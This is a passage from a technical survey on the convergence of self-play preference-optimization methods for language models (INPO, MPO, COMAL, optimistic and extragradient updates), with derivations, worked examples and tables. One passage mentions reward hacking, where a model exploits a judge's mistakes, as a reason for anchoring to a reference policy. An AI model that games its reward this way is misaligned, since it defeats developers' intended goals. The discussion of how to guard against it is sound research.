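An anchor doesn't guarantee convergence if the steps are too large. Consider the three-response cycle with a uniform reference, so that the regularized equilibrium is also uniform. Near it, each round of INPO multiplies the deviation by

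(1 − ητ) ± iηa/√3.

The first part shrinks the deviation and the second rotates it. The distance from the equilibrium shrinks only if (1 − ητ)² + η²a²/3 is below 1, which means

η < 2τ/(τ² + a²/3).

With a = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the limit is exactly η = 5.

| Step size η | Weight on π_t in the reference | Change in distance per round | Behavior near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −8% | Converges |
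| 2.5 | 0.75 | −13% | Converges fastest |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | Neither shrinks nor grows to first order |
| 10 | 0 | +73% | Oscillates |

For η = 1, the linear rate derived above applies, so the policy converges from any starting point. With larger steps in the stable range, it is guaranteed to converge only if it starts close enough to the fixed point.

The last row is a natural way to run the loop. When η = 1/τ, the latest policy drops out of the reference, and each round solves the full problem of beating the latest policy while staying close to the original model. Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first round gives (0.377, 0.114, 0.509). The policy gives response 1 about 90% of the time after the fourth round, response 3 about 89% after the fifth, and response 2 about 88% after the sixth. Exploitability is about 0.24, four times its starting value. The policy can't converge because the uniform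 policy is the only fixed point and nearby policies move away from it.

Even if a developer penalizes distance from the original model in every round, training can still cycle through best replies in a softened form. The penalty limits how extreme each policy becomes, but for the policy to change smoothly between rounds, the reference must also include the latest policy. When each round is solved fully, training converges near the equilibrium only if τ exceeds a/√3, which is 0.17 at a = 0.3. For the weaker cycle that three consistent annotators can produce, with a = 1/6, the threshold is 0.096, so τ = 0.1 is barely enough.

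### Refreshing the reference and mixing the opponent

Chen and colleagues analyze the broader family of updates described earlier. In this family, α is the latest policy's weight in the reference and λ is its share of the opponent. The rest of each comes from a fixed source π_0. Their β is our step size η.

Their Proposition 12 covers the three-response cycle when π_ref and π_0 are both uniform. It proves that the uniform policy is unstable if

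α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1.

Policies that start close to the uniform policy then spiral around it without converging. INPO is the case with λ = 1 and α = 1 − ητ, which gives the limit η = 5 computed above.

Their Theorem 13 gives a condition under which the loop converges from every starting point for any preference matrix:

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖A‖ < 1,

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the margin matrix can stretch a vector. The proof follows two policies through one round and compares their log-probabilities. The reference keeps a share α of the difference between them. The win rates contribute at most ηλ‖A‖/2 times the difference, because converting log-probabilities into probabilities shrinks differences by at least half. If the total is below 1, every round brings all policies closer together, so they must converge to a single point.

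Chen and colleagues describe the condition as conservative, and our example shows how conservative it is. For the three-response cycle, ‖A‖ is a√3, or 0.52 at a = 0.3. With INPO's values, η cancels and the condition becomes τ > 0.26. At τ = 0.1 the theorem therefore does not guarantee convergence for any step size, although the policy converges from every starting point for η up to 1.

The gap widens with more responses. The general bound on ‖A‖ is (K − 1)/2 for K responses, so the required τ can grow with the number of possible responses. The result is better for sparse matrices, where each response ties with all but d others and α + ηλd/4 < 1 is enough. But it is hard to see why most pairs of a language model's possible responses would tie exactly.

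They draw practical advice from the two results: take smaller steps, use less on-policy data, or keep the reference closer to the original model. Each of these stabilizes the loop, but each can also change where it ends up. When λ = 1, the fixed point of their update is the regularized equilibrium with

τ = (1 − α)/η.

Lowering either η or α while holding the other fixed therefore strengthens the anchor. A developer who wants smaller steps toward the same equilibrium has to raise α as η falls, as INPO's formula does.

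Reducing the on-policy share λ changes the target in another way, because the policy then plays partly against a fixed opponent. Suppose that π_ref and π_0 are both (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (1 − α)/η is 0.1. We calculate that the fixed point has exploitability 0.047 when λ = 1, 0.073 when λ = 1/2 and 0.143 when λ = 0. The starting policy's exploitability is 0.06, so replacing half the opponent's responses with old ones makes the final policy easier to beat than the starting policy. This effect can't appear in Proposition 12 because its π_0 is uniform, which is the minimax policy of that game.

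#### Simulations on HelpSteer

Chen and colleagues also run their update on preference matrices built from HelpSteer, a dataset of 35,331 model responses that people scored on several attributes. Most prompts have at least four responses, so they use 4×4 matrices. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they choose one attribute at random and set P(y,y′) = σ(s − s′), where s and s′ are the scores of y and y′ on that attribute. Filtering leaves 118 matrices that contain a cycle and 4,924 that are strongly transitive (defined below). They run the loop for 3,000 rounds on each matrix, starting from a uniform policy that also serves as the reference.

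On the cyclic matrices, cycling is measured by how much each response's probability varies over the run, and it increases on average as either α or ηλ increases. The amount of cycling differs widely between matrices when these parameters are high, which makes sense because the threshold depends on the margins. On the strongly transitive matrices, the entropy of the final policy falls close to zero as either parameter increases, so the policy gives the same response almost every time.

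For a single cyclic matrix, they show the first 100 rounds and say that the policy keeps oscillating at (α, ηλ) = (0.45, 8) and at (0.9, 0.4). The first result is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the update as they define it. The linear-rate argument, with α in place of 1 − ητ and ηλ in place of η, guarantees convergence whenever (ηλ/2)² ≤ α(1 − α). At the second setting this is 0.04 ≤ 0.09, so the divergence should fall by at least 10% a round for any preference matrix. The 0.4 may be a misprint for 4.

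The simulations support the formulas for matrices less regular than the three-response cycle, but they involve no language model. They also give little evidence of how common cycles are. The scores on any one attribute form a ranking, so a cycle can appear only because different pairs are compared on different attributes, such as helpfulness for one pair and verbosity for the next. A person comparing the same responses might weigh the attributes the same way each time and never produce a cycle.

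### Collapse when preferences form a ranking

When preferences are transitive, the risk is instead that the policy converges too far. A ranking is strongly transitive if the preference between two responses never gets weaker as the distance between them in the ranking grows. Formally, if response 1 ranks above 2 and 2 above 3, then P(1,3) is at least as large as both P(1,2) and P(2,3). Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. The strict version also requires each response to do better than the next one in the ranking against at least one opponent.

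Theorem 14 of Chen and colleagues covers the strict version in two cases. If α = 1, the policy converges to the top response, and after some round its entropy falls every time. If α is below 1, full collapse is impossible, but the policy may come close. After enough rounds the top response's probability is at least

1 − 1/(exp(ηλδ/(2(1 − α))) − 1),

where δ is the smallest difference between two neighbors' win rates against π_0, multiplied by 1 − λ.

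The proof follows the log-ratio r of two neighboring responses. In each round,

r_{t+1} = α · r_t + (1 − α) · r_ref + η · (difference in win rates),

where r_ref is the same log-ratio under the reference. The last term always favors the better response, so its effect accumulates. When α = 1 it accumulates without limit. Otherwise, r ends up above r_ref by at least ηδ/(1 − α), which is δ/τ.

A simpler example with λ = 1 shows the dependence on τ. Suppose the judge prefers one of two responses 60% of the time and the reference gives each with probability 1/2. At the regularized equilibrium, the log-ratio of their probabilities is 0.1/τ. With τ = 0.1, the model gives the preferred response 73% of the time and the other 27%. With τ = 0.01, it gives the other response only about 0.005% of the time.

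Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is largely insensitive to the choice of reference, and that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent it. This seems too strong for language models. The proof shows that r exceeds r_ref by a certain amount, but the printed bound on the top response omits r_ref. The bound still holds if the reference is uniform or already ranks the responses correctly. If the reference strongly favors a worse response, however, r_ref is a large negative number and the top response may never become common. The same proof also shows that an anchored log-ratio can move by at most 10 when τ = 0.1 and λ = 1, so a best response that starts out e²⁰ times less likely than its neighbor remains at least e¹⁰ times less likely.

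### The same results for iterative DPO

Iterative DPO has no closed form, but Chen and colleagues prove a parallel set of results using the balance condition for its fitted scores. For the three-response cycle with uniform π_ref and π_0, the uniform policy fails to attract nearby policies if

α² + 16a²η²λ²/3 ≥ 1,

where η is now the inverse of the usual DPO coefficient. The factor of 16 is the square of the factor of four we found when comparing one round of DPO with one round of multiplicative weights.

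A common setup samples from the latest model, keeps the original model as the reference and trains each round separately, so λ = 1 and α = 0. If training reached the minimum of the loss, stability would require a DPO coefficient above 0.69 for a = 0.3, and above 0.38 for the annotators' cycle, where a = 1/6. Both thresholds are well above the usual 0.1. Developers don't routinely report violent oscillation, but this is only weak evidence that these loops are stable, because real runs stop well short of the minimum and last only a few rounds.

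Their stability theorem for DPO is much weaker than the one for IPO. It requires

α + ηλ/(p² · s) < 1,

where p is 1 − λ times the smallest probability in π_0 and s is the slope of the logistic function at the largest spread of the fitted scores. That slope is never more than 1/4. With three equally likely responses in π_0, half the data on-policy and α = 0, the DPO coefficient would have to be at least 72. With a response of probability 10⁻²⁰ in π_0, it would have to be above 10⁴⁰. The theorem shows that a stable range exists, but it can't help anyone choose a coefficient.

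### The price of the anchor

Some opponent usually beats the regularized equilibrium more than half the time, and the equilibrium inequality limits by how much. Let the opponent always give response y. Its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/π_ref(y)), and therefore

P(y ≻ π*_τ) − 1/2 ≤ τ · log(1/π_ref(y)).

When τ = 0.1, a response with a 10% probability under the reference policy can exploit the equilibrium by a margin of at most 0.23. No margin can exceed 1/2, so at this τ the bound is informative only for responses with a reference probability above e⁻⁵ (about 0.7%). Almost every complete response a language model could write has a lower reference probability than that.

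The exact margin of y against the equilibrium is

τ · [log(π*_τ(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π*_τ ‖ π_ref)],

which is often well below the bound. In the three-response cycle with reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), we calculate the following. The last two columns use the linear approximation near each equilibrium.

| τ | Regularized equilibrium | Exploitability | Largest stable step | Rounds to halve the distance at the best step |
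|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510, 0.275, 0.215 | 0.070 | Any up to 1/τ | Under 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.410, 0.253, 0.337 | 0.047 | 5.2 | About 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.338, 0.323, 0.339 | 0.005 | 0.66 | About 420 |

Reducing the anchor strength τ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts exploitability by a factor of ten but makes convergence about 90 times slower. Raising τ to 1 gives an equilibrium that is easier to exploit than the reference, whose exploitability is 0.06. A strongly anchored policy moves slightly toward the best reply to the reference, and when preferences form a cycle, that move can make the policy easier to exploit.

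Even without a cycle, the penalty can keep the model far from what the judge prefers. Suppose the reference gives a good answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one otherwise, and the judge prefers the good one in 90% of comparisons. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives the good answer only 36% of the time, and an opponent that always gives it wins 76% of comparisons against this equilibrium. For a developer who takes the judge's preferences as the goal, this is bias, because the penalty keeps the model from consistently giving an answer that it can already produce and that the judge clearly prefers.

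The other view is that a developer should not trust the judge that far from the reference. Munos and colleagues introduce the penalty for cases where the judge is more accurate on responses the reference is likely to generate, or where the trained policy must stay close to one known to be safe. Zhang and colleagues say that staying near the reference helps avoid reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's mistakes. In the first version of their paper, they also say the penalty helps control response length.

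The strength of this protection depends on τ, because log-ratios can shift by at most 1/τ. With τ = 0.1, exact training from the reference can multiply a response's probability by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the preference model wrongly rates some strange text above everything else, and the reference gives that text a probability of 10⁻²⁰, its probability stays below 10⁻¹⁵. Without an anchor, the same text would be a Condorcet winner under the preference model, and the idealized loop would eventually produce it every time. With τ = 0.01, the limit is e¹⁰⁰, which is too high to keep the text rare.

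The same limit holds back a text that is better than everything else, because the penalty depends only on how often the reference writes a response. Which view is right therefore depends on the judge. If the judge is a small preference model trained on ordinary responses, its rankings of texts far outside that range are probably unreliable, so the lower win rate may not matter. The case for a strong anchor is much weaker when developers have reliable human comparisons of the new responses. If a developer wants the anchor only to stop the cycling, moving it during training can remove the bias toward the original reference.

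## Methods whose last policy approaches the unregularized minimax policy

A fixed anchor stops the policy from cycling, but the policy then settles away from the minimax policy. To remove this bias, a method needs an inward pull that vanishes at the minimax policy and nowhere else. Some methods get such a pull by moving the anchor during training and others by predicting the opponent's next policy, and both approximate the same ideal training round.

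### Playing against the next policy

Multiplicative weights rewards responses for beating π_t, but the opponent has changed by the time the round is over. The policy is always reacting to a position it has just left, so it overshoots. An ideal round would use win rates against the new policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+1})).

Because π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the equation, we can't compute it directly. But exactly one policy satisfies the equation, since the equation is the condition for the regularized equilibrium with π_t as the reference and τ = 1/η. Optimization theorists call this update the proximal point method, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Martinet's 1970 work.

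To see why the ideal round moves inward, take logarithms:

log π_{t+1}(y) − log π_t(y) = η · (Aπ_{t+1})(y) − log Z.

Averaging over responses drawn from π_{t+1} removes the middle term, because a policy ties with itself, and gives log Z = −KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t). Averaging over a minimax policy π* instead, and substituting for log Z, gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − η · [P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2].

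Both subtracted terms are nonnegative because no policy beats a minimax policy, so the divergence from π* falls in every round that the policy changes. This holds for any preference matrix and any step size, as long as the starting policy gives some probability to every response that π* uses. With plain multiplicative weights, the divergence from a minimax policy with full support never falls.

In the three-response cycle, the ideal round multiplies a small distance from the uniform policy by 1/√(1 + η²a²/3). With a = 0.3, this factor is about 0.985 at η = 1 and exactly 0.5 at η = 10.

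### Moving the anchor

The ideal round is a regularized game, so any method that solves such games can approximate it. We anchor the policy to its current version, train until it reaches the regularized equilibrium, make that equilibrium the new anchor, and repeat. Each repetition is an outer step, and the training rounds within it are inner rounds.

Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with τ = 0.1 and solving each game exactly, we get the following.

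| Outer step | Policy | KL from the minimax policy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.410, 0.253, 0.337 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.328, 0.296, 0.376 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.313, 0.335, 0.352 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.324, 0.344, 0.332 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

With a fixed anchor, the policy would have stopped at the first outer step. The policy still rotates as it moves inward, so exploitability falls unevenly, while the divergence falls by about three quarters at each outer step.

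Two papers proposed this loop for language models at about the same time. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call their version MPO and solve the inner games with magnetic mirror descent. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, call theirs a meta-algorithm because the inner solver can be any of several existing methods. Their main implementation uses INPO.

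Wang and colleagues prove that each exact outer step moves the policy strictly closer to the set of minimax policies unless it is already in that set. Liu and colleagues prove that the divergence never increases and that the policies converge to a minimax policy. Their result holds for any fixed τ above zero, so a developer can keep the anchor strong throughout instead of lowering τ to reduce the bias.

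Their convergence theorem assumes that some minimax policy gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. The proof needs this assumption, although the derivation above shows that the fall in divergence does not depend on it. A language model gives every text a positive probability, so taken literally, the assumption requires a minimax policy that sometimes answers with nonsense.

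Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a three-response game with known preferences. Mirror descent, iterative DPO and SPPO did not converge, and INPO converged to the wrong policy. COMAL's equilibrium gap fell below 10⁻⁹ within a few thousand iterations. The experiment is a fair check of the theory, but it uses exact win rates and a policy that chooses among only three responses.

#### How fast the outer loop converges

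The linear rate claimed in MPO's abstract applies to the inner games. For the original game, Wang and colleagues prove that the duality gap after N outer steps is of order 1/√N. Their proof requires a penalty built from a smooth function and uses squared distance. The entropy function behind the KL divergence is not smooth near zero probability, so the theorem does not cover the KL penalty that MPO uses.

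The convergence theorem for COMAL has no rate. In the 2026 version of *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues state that about 1/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for an error of ε in the original game, but this rate comes from solving a single game with a fixed, weak anchor (τ proportional to ε). Their theorem for the inner solver allows steps of at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), so the divergence shrinks by a fraction of about τ² each round and the number of rounds grows as 1/τ².

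In the three-response cycle, the outer loop converges linearly, consistent with the table, but rare responses can delay convergence. An outer step multiplies a response's probability by at most about e^(m/τ), where m is the response's margin against the new policy. If m = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, a response that starts at probability 10⁻²⁰ needs at least about 46 outer steps to become common.

#### When to move the anchor

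Solving each inner game exactly would take infinitely many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that approximate solutions are enough if each one makes sufficient progress. They regard this as an advance over MPO's main theorems, which assume exact solutions. In practice, both methods move the anchor on a schedule, and the choice of schedule matters a lot.

If the anchor moves after every round, the method is plain multiplicative weights again, because INPO's first round from a new anchor uses the same update. We calculated how the distance from the uniform policy changes in the three-response cycle for INPO with η = 1, τ = 0.1 and a = 0.3.

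| Inner rounds between moves | Change in distance per move |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5% |
| 3 | +2.7% |
| 5 | +1.0% |
| 6 | −1.0% |
| 10 | −15% |
| 20 | −58% |

With five or fewer inner rounds before the anchor moves, the policy still spirals outward. About 20 rounds is best, with an average reduction of roughly 4% a round. The right number depends on the step size and the margins, which differ between prompts, so it's safer to move the anchor too late, which wastes some rounds, than too early, which can bring the cycling back.

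In a more important departure from MPO's theory, Wang and colleagues' practical version replaces the opponent and the reference at the same time, so the opponent stays frozen throughout the inner loop. The inner problem's exact solution is then one step of plain multiplicative weights with η = 1/α, where α is their symbol for τ. Their safety experiments use α = 0.2, so η = 5 if the inner problem is solved completely. In the three-response cycle, that step size would increase the distance from the minimax policy by 32% each time the anchor moves. Actual training probably takes a smaller step, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover this version of the algorithm. COMAL with INPO avoids the problem because its inner opponent is always the latest policy.

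#### Keeping a fixed anchor as well

Tiapkin and colleagues use the proximal point method to find the regularized equilibrium, and the moving anchor only makes that equilibrium easier to reach. They contrast this use with COMAL's, so their method should not be counted among those that remove the bias.

They begin with self-play by gradient steps on a network's parameters, which has the same gradient as online IPO up to scaling and clipping. They prove that its last policy converges if the fixed penalty is strong enough. In their simulations with a weak penalty, progress can reverse during training, but they leave open whether convergence requires a strong penalty or only their proof does.

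To remove the condition, they add a second KL penalty toward the policy from the previous outer step. The two penalties act together like a single stronger one, anchored at a geometric mixture of the fixed reference and the previous policy. If the fixed penalty has strength τ and the moving one has strength τ/s, then after k outer steps

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_k) ≤ (1 + s/2)^(−k) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_0) + 2e/τ²,

where e measures the error left by the inner solver. With τ = 0.1 the last term is 200e, so the inner games have to be solved accurately.

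The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the outer loop with a moving anchor whose weights are an exponential moving average of the trained model's weights. In simulated preference games with a neural policy, averaged over 25 random seeds, it came closer to the regularized equilibrium than online IPO, Nash-MD, EGPO and online DPO did. Tiapkin and colleagues set the penalty for departing from the moving anchor to ten times the penalty for departing from the fixed one. The moving average follows the policy more slowly as training proceeds, so the method gradually comes to have two nearly fixed anchors.

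### Predicting the opponent's next policy

The alternative to an inner loop is to estimate the win rates against π_{t+1} from those already measured. If the margins change by the same amount in the next round as they did in the last one, then

Aπ_{t+1} ≈ Aπ_t + (Aπ_t − Aπ_{t−1}) = 2Aπ_t − Aπ_{t−1}.

Substituting this into the ideal round gives optimistic multiplicative weights:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + 2η · Aπ_t − η · Aπ_{t−1},

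where θ is the vector of log-probabilities, up to a constant that normalization removes. Daskalakis and Panageas gave the 2018 proof that its last policy converges when the equilibrium is unique. Each round requires one new set of win rates, just as the plain update does.

We can derive the inward pull in the same way as the outward drift of plain self-play. If π* has full support, averaging the update over π* removes both margin terms. The change in KL(π* ‖ π) is then log Z_t, where Z_t is the average of exp(η · (2Aπ_t − Aπ_{t−1})(y)) over responses drawn from π_t. For small steps,

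log Z_t ≈ −η · [P(π_t ≻ π_{t−1}) − 1/2] + (η²/2) · V,

where V is the variance of the margins under π_t. The second term is the outward drift. The first is new, and its size depends on how often the current policy beats its predecessor. One round of self-play raises that win rate above 1/2 by about ηV, so the first term is about −η²V. The inward pull is therefore twice as strong as the outward drift, leaving a net change of −η²V/2.

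The optimistic update uses a high win rate against the previous version to move the policy toward the minimax policy, whereas in plain self-play that win rate does not indicate progress.

With the starting policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and η = 1, the first optimistic update is the same as plain multiplicative weights because there is no history yet, so it raises the divergence to 0.0720 as before. In the second round, plain multiplicative weights raises the divergence to 0.0738, while the optimistic update lowers it to 0.0704.

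Extragradient methods take a trial step from π_t to a temporary policy, which stands in for the next opponent. The judge compares responses against that policy. The methods then return to π_t and take the real step using these measured win rates rather than predicted ones. This requires two sets of comparisons per round.

The four updates behave as follows near the uniform policy, with η = 1 and a = 0.3.

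| Update | Factor on the distance per round | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplicative weights | 1.015 | None |
| Optimistic | 0.984 | 3.3 |
| Extragradient | 0.985 | 5.8 |
| Exact proximal point | 0.985 | Any |

Each round of the optimistic method multiplies the distance to the minimax policy by √((1 + √(1 − 4η²a²/3))/2), for steps η up to about 2.9. At η = 1, the latest policy's exploitability falls from 0.06 to below 0.01 in about 140 rounds. The method doesn't need to store old versions. Small steps converge slowly because the pull toward the minimax policy is proportional to η². The distance halves in about 4,600 rounds at η = 0.1, compared with 44 at η = 1.

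#### EGPO and ONPO

EGPO, the method of Zhou, Fazel and Du, applies extragradient steps to the game with a fixed anchor. The anchor's bias remains, but the policy converges much faster because extragradient steps are stable without an anchor and so can be large even when the anchor is weak. In the three-response cycle with τ = 0.01 and η = 1, we calculate that EGPO halves the distance in about 28 rounds, or 55 sets of comparisons, while INPO needs about 420 rounds at its best step size.

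To get the error in the original game down to ε, τ has to be about proportional to ε. Ordinary mirror descent then needs steps of order τ and makes progress of order τ² per round, so it takes about 1/ε² rounds. Extragradient steps make progress of order τ per round, so about 1/ε rounds are enough.

ONPO, which Zhang and others proposed in 2025, is based on optimistic mirror descent. With a KL penalty and exact fitting, optimistic mirror descent is the same update as optimistic multiplicative weights, so two convergence results apply to an ideal version of ONPO. Its average policy reaches a gap of ε in about 1/ε rounds in every preference game. Its last policy also converges at a linear rate in games that meet an extra condition. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists only the first result for ONPO and lists the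 second under optimistic multiplicative weights, which makes the rates appear to disagree.

In practice, ONPO runs an inner optimization in each round to fit a new policy to the update, while Chen, Zhou and colleagues take a single gradient step.

### The guarantees side by side

The table gives rates up to logarithmic factors, with ε as the target error.

| Method | Proven rate | Game | Policy covered | Inner optimization |
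|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | Linear | Each anchored game | Last | Yes |
| MPO, over outer steps | 1/√N, with a smooth penalty | Original | Last | Yes |
| COMAL, moving anchor | Converges, no rate given | Original | Last | Yes |
| COMAL's inner solver, weak anchor | 1/ε² rounds | Original | Last | Yes |
| Proximal point self-play | Linear in outer steps | Regularized | Last | Yes |
| ONPO | 1/ε rounds | Original | Average | Yes |
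| EGPO | 1/ε rounds, with τ proportional to ε | Original | Last | No |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Linear after an initial period | Original, with full support | Last | No |

Methods with "inner optimization" train a network toward a temporary target in each round before the next round can begin. Chen, Zhou and colleagues consider this a serious practical drawback. They compared the methods on random preference matrices, giving those with inner optimization ten gradient steps per round. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge at any setting they tried, and took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the single-step methods. More inner steps might have made them converge, but would have taken even longer.

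In the same tests, optimistic multiplicative weights converged linearly on every 10-response matrix when each response had its own parameter. It also did best when a neural network represented a policy over 100 responses, though the gap was noisier. The regularized methods leveled off at an error set by their penalty of 0.001. The researchers lacked the resources to try optimistic multiplicative weights on a language model.

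### When the linear rate applies

The theorem of Chen, Zhou and colleagues has two main conditions. First, some minimax policy must give every response a positive probability. Second, the step size times the largest margin must be below 1/2, which holds in our example because 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. This limit is conservative, since the policy is stable near equilibrium at twice that value.

This second condition fails whenever some response y loses strictly to a minimax policy π*, because no minimax policy can then use y. If a minimax policy π′ did use y, it would have to tie with π*, since neither can lose. But no response has a positive margin against π*, and y has a negative one, so π′ would lose. The theorem therefore never applies when there is a Condorcet winner. It also doesn't apply to the earlier four-response example in which response 4 dies out, because that response loses to the uniform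 mixture of the other three.

Full support becomes very unlikely as the number of responses grows. A minimax policy with full support must satisfy Aπ = 0. If each margin comes independently from a continuous distribution symmetric around zero, this equation has no solution for an even number of responses. For an odd number K, the solution is unique up to scale, and its entries all have the same sign with probability 2^(1−K). This probability is one in four for three responses and about one in a thousand for eleven. Chen, Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by building most of their matrices so that several randomly chosen policies satisfied the equation.

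Wei and others proved earlier that optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly when the minimax policy is unique, even if it doesn't use every response. Chen, Zhou and colleagues object that preference matrices typically have infinitely many minimax policies. This seems doubtful for margins drawn at random, which almost always give a unique minimax policy, but it is true when two responses are exact duplicates. Even then the objection isn't serious, because duplicates receive identical updates. The ratio of their probabilities never changes, so we can treat them as one response.

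The newer theorem's main advantage is its constants. Both rates contain a factor that depends on p, the smallest probability in the minimax policy. This factor is K^(−3/p) for K responses in the older theorem and p³ in the newer one. For a uniform minimax policy over ten responses, the factors are 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³. But if a minimax policy over complete texts gave one text a probability of 10⁻²⁰, p³ would be 10⁻⁶⁰, so neither theorem gives a useful rate for a language model.

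It is also hard to predict when linear convergence will begin. Chen, Zhou and colleagues show that the policy can come close to an equilibrium among the common responses while a rare response still beats it. The latest policy then barely changes, so the training curve would look as if the loop had converged, although the rare response's probability is growing exponentially. A response with probability 10⁻²⁰ and a margin of 0.1 needs about 460 rounds at η = 1 to become common.

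#### Linear in each game, but not at one speed

As noted earlier, Cai and others proved in 2024 in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that the optimistic update's last policy has no uniform rate. Both theorems are compatible with this result because every suitable game has some positive linear rate, but no single positive rate works for all of them.

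The same thing happens in preference games. Suppose response 1 beats response 2 by 0.3, response 3 beats response 1 by 0.3, and response 2 beats response 3 by b. The minimax policy then gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities proportional to b, 0.3 and 0.3. Near that policy with η = 1, the distance to it takes 44 rounds to halve if b is 0.3, about 940 if b is 0.01 and about 9,300 if b is 0.001.

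The delay can also leave the policy highly exploitable. In the small-step approximation, if the policy starts at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) with b = 0.001, response 1 soon almost disappears and response 3 has about 86% of the probability. Response 2 then gains on response 3 so slowly that it needs about 1,800 rounds to become equally probable. Response 1 loses throughout this period, and its log-probability falls by about 220. Once response 2 is more probable than response 3, response 1 is the best reply, but it needs another 1,800 rounds to recover. Meanwhile, exploitability climbs to about 0.22 and stays above 0.1 for more than a thousand rounds.

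If b is ten times smaller, each of these periods is about ten times longer. For any training budget, we can therefore choose a margin small enough that the policy is still highly exploitable when training ends, even though it would eventually converge with more training.

The word "forgetful" in the title refers to this buildup of old losses. A fixed anchor limits the buildup to 1/τ per log-ratio, but moving the anchor removes that limit because each new anchor contains all the earlier changes. MPO and COMAL therefore carry old losses forward too, although each outer step covers the equivalent of several ordinary rounds.

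### What sampled comparisons do to the rates

All the convergence rates so far assume exact win rates for every response. A judge provides only sampled comparisons, and a language model has too many possible responses to list.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues match their update with a single gradient step by training on pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all the options. Uniform sampling is easy with 100 options, but a text drawn uniformly from all those a language model could produce is a meaningless string of tokens. Tiapkin and colleagues make the same criticism of EGPO. Sampling from the current policy would avoid meaningless texts, but the gradient step would then give little weight to rare responses, and the proof requires the probabilities of those responses to recover. An inner optimization, like the one in INPO or ONPO, avoids uniform sampling in principle but takes more computation.

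Smaller steps do not reduce the effect of noisy comparisons on the optimistic update. Its pull toward the minimax policy and the variance that noise adds in each round are both proportional to η², where η is the step size, so they balance at the same distance from that policy whatever the step size. With a fixed anchor, the pull is instead proportional to η, so smaller steps do average out the noise.

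We estimated how many comparisons per response each round needs to keep average exploitability at 0.01. The estimates are for the three-response cycle with a = 0.3, and the anchored method is INPO with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference.

| Step size η | Optimistic update | Fixed anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,100 | about 340 |
| 0.1 | about 1,800 | about 27 |

The anchored method has no bias in this example because its reference is already the minimax policy. Moving the anchor should keep much of the advantage even with a poor reference, because a developer can use small steps to average out noise in each inner game before moving the anchor.

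The optimistic update needs more comparisons per round as the error ε shrinks, and this number grows as 1/ε². The total number of comparisons therefore also grows as about 1/ε², even though convergence is linear in rounds. Halving the error takes only a fixed number of extra rounds but about four times as many comparisons.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence rates for sampled comparisons with a fixed anchor, again using batches that grow during training. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, self-play needs about 1/ε² comparisons over 1/ε rounds. For a policy that generalizes across prompts, their general bounds are 1/ε⁴ comparisons over 1/ε² rounds. At ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 comparisons in the single-prompt case and 100 million in the general case, before constants that depend on the strength of the penalty and on the reference policy. Adding their moving anchor does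 not change the order of these rates, and it removes the need for a strong fixed penalty.

They need growing batches because they measure the policy against its best reply. That reply changes whenever the policy does, so noise in the update moves the target too. In our linear approximation, an anchored policy with shrinking steps converges even with a constant batch size, so the need for growing batches may come from the method of proof. They suggest using variance reduction, which reuses earlier gradient estimates, to reduce the number of comparisons.

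## What experiments on language models show

Cycling is easy to produce in a small game with known preferences, as Liu and colleagues showed with a three-response test. It is harder to identify in language models that write free text. Several training runs get better and then worse, but none of the experiments below establishes that a preference cycle was the cause, and the judge in the runs with the clearest declines could not have produced such a cycle.

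### What would count as a cycle

The win rate against the previous version cannot distinguish cycling from progress. The inequality derived earlier shows that, with an exact fit, each new version beats the last one whatever the preferences are.

The win rate against a fixed opponent is only slightly more informative. If a policy cycles, its win rate against the initial model rises and then eventually falls below 50%, but a model that gets worse for some other reason can show the same pattern. In the three-response cycle, the win rate against a fixed uniform policy stays at 50% however much the trained policy changes.

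Comparing models only with a weak fixed opponent also hides large differences between them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with several methods. The DPO model and the COMAL model each beat the starting model in 90.68% of comparisons, but the COMAL model beat the DPO model in 79.5% of their comparisons with each other.

A better test is a round-robin among checkpoints, in which the developer samples each checkpoint's responses to the same held-out prompts and has the judge compare every pair of checkpoints. If the policy is cycling through best replies, version t+2 loses to version t. With smaller training steps, a later version starts losing to an earlier one only after half a loop. Cycling therefore shows up as a version that beats all its recent predecessors but loses to an older one.

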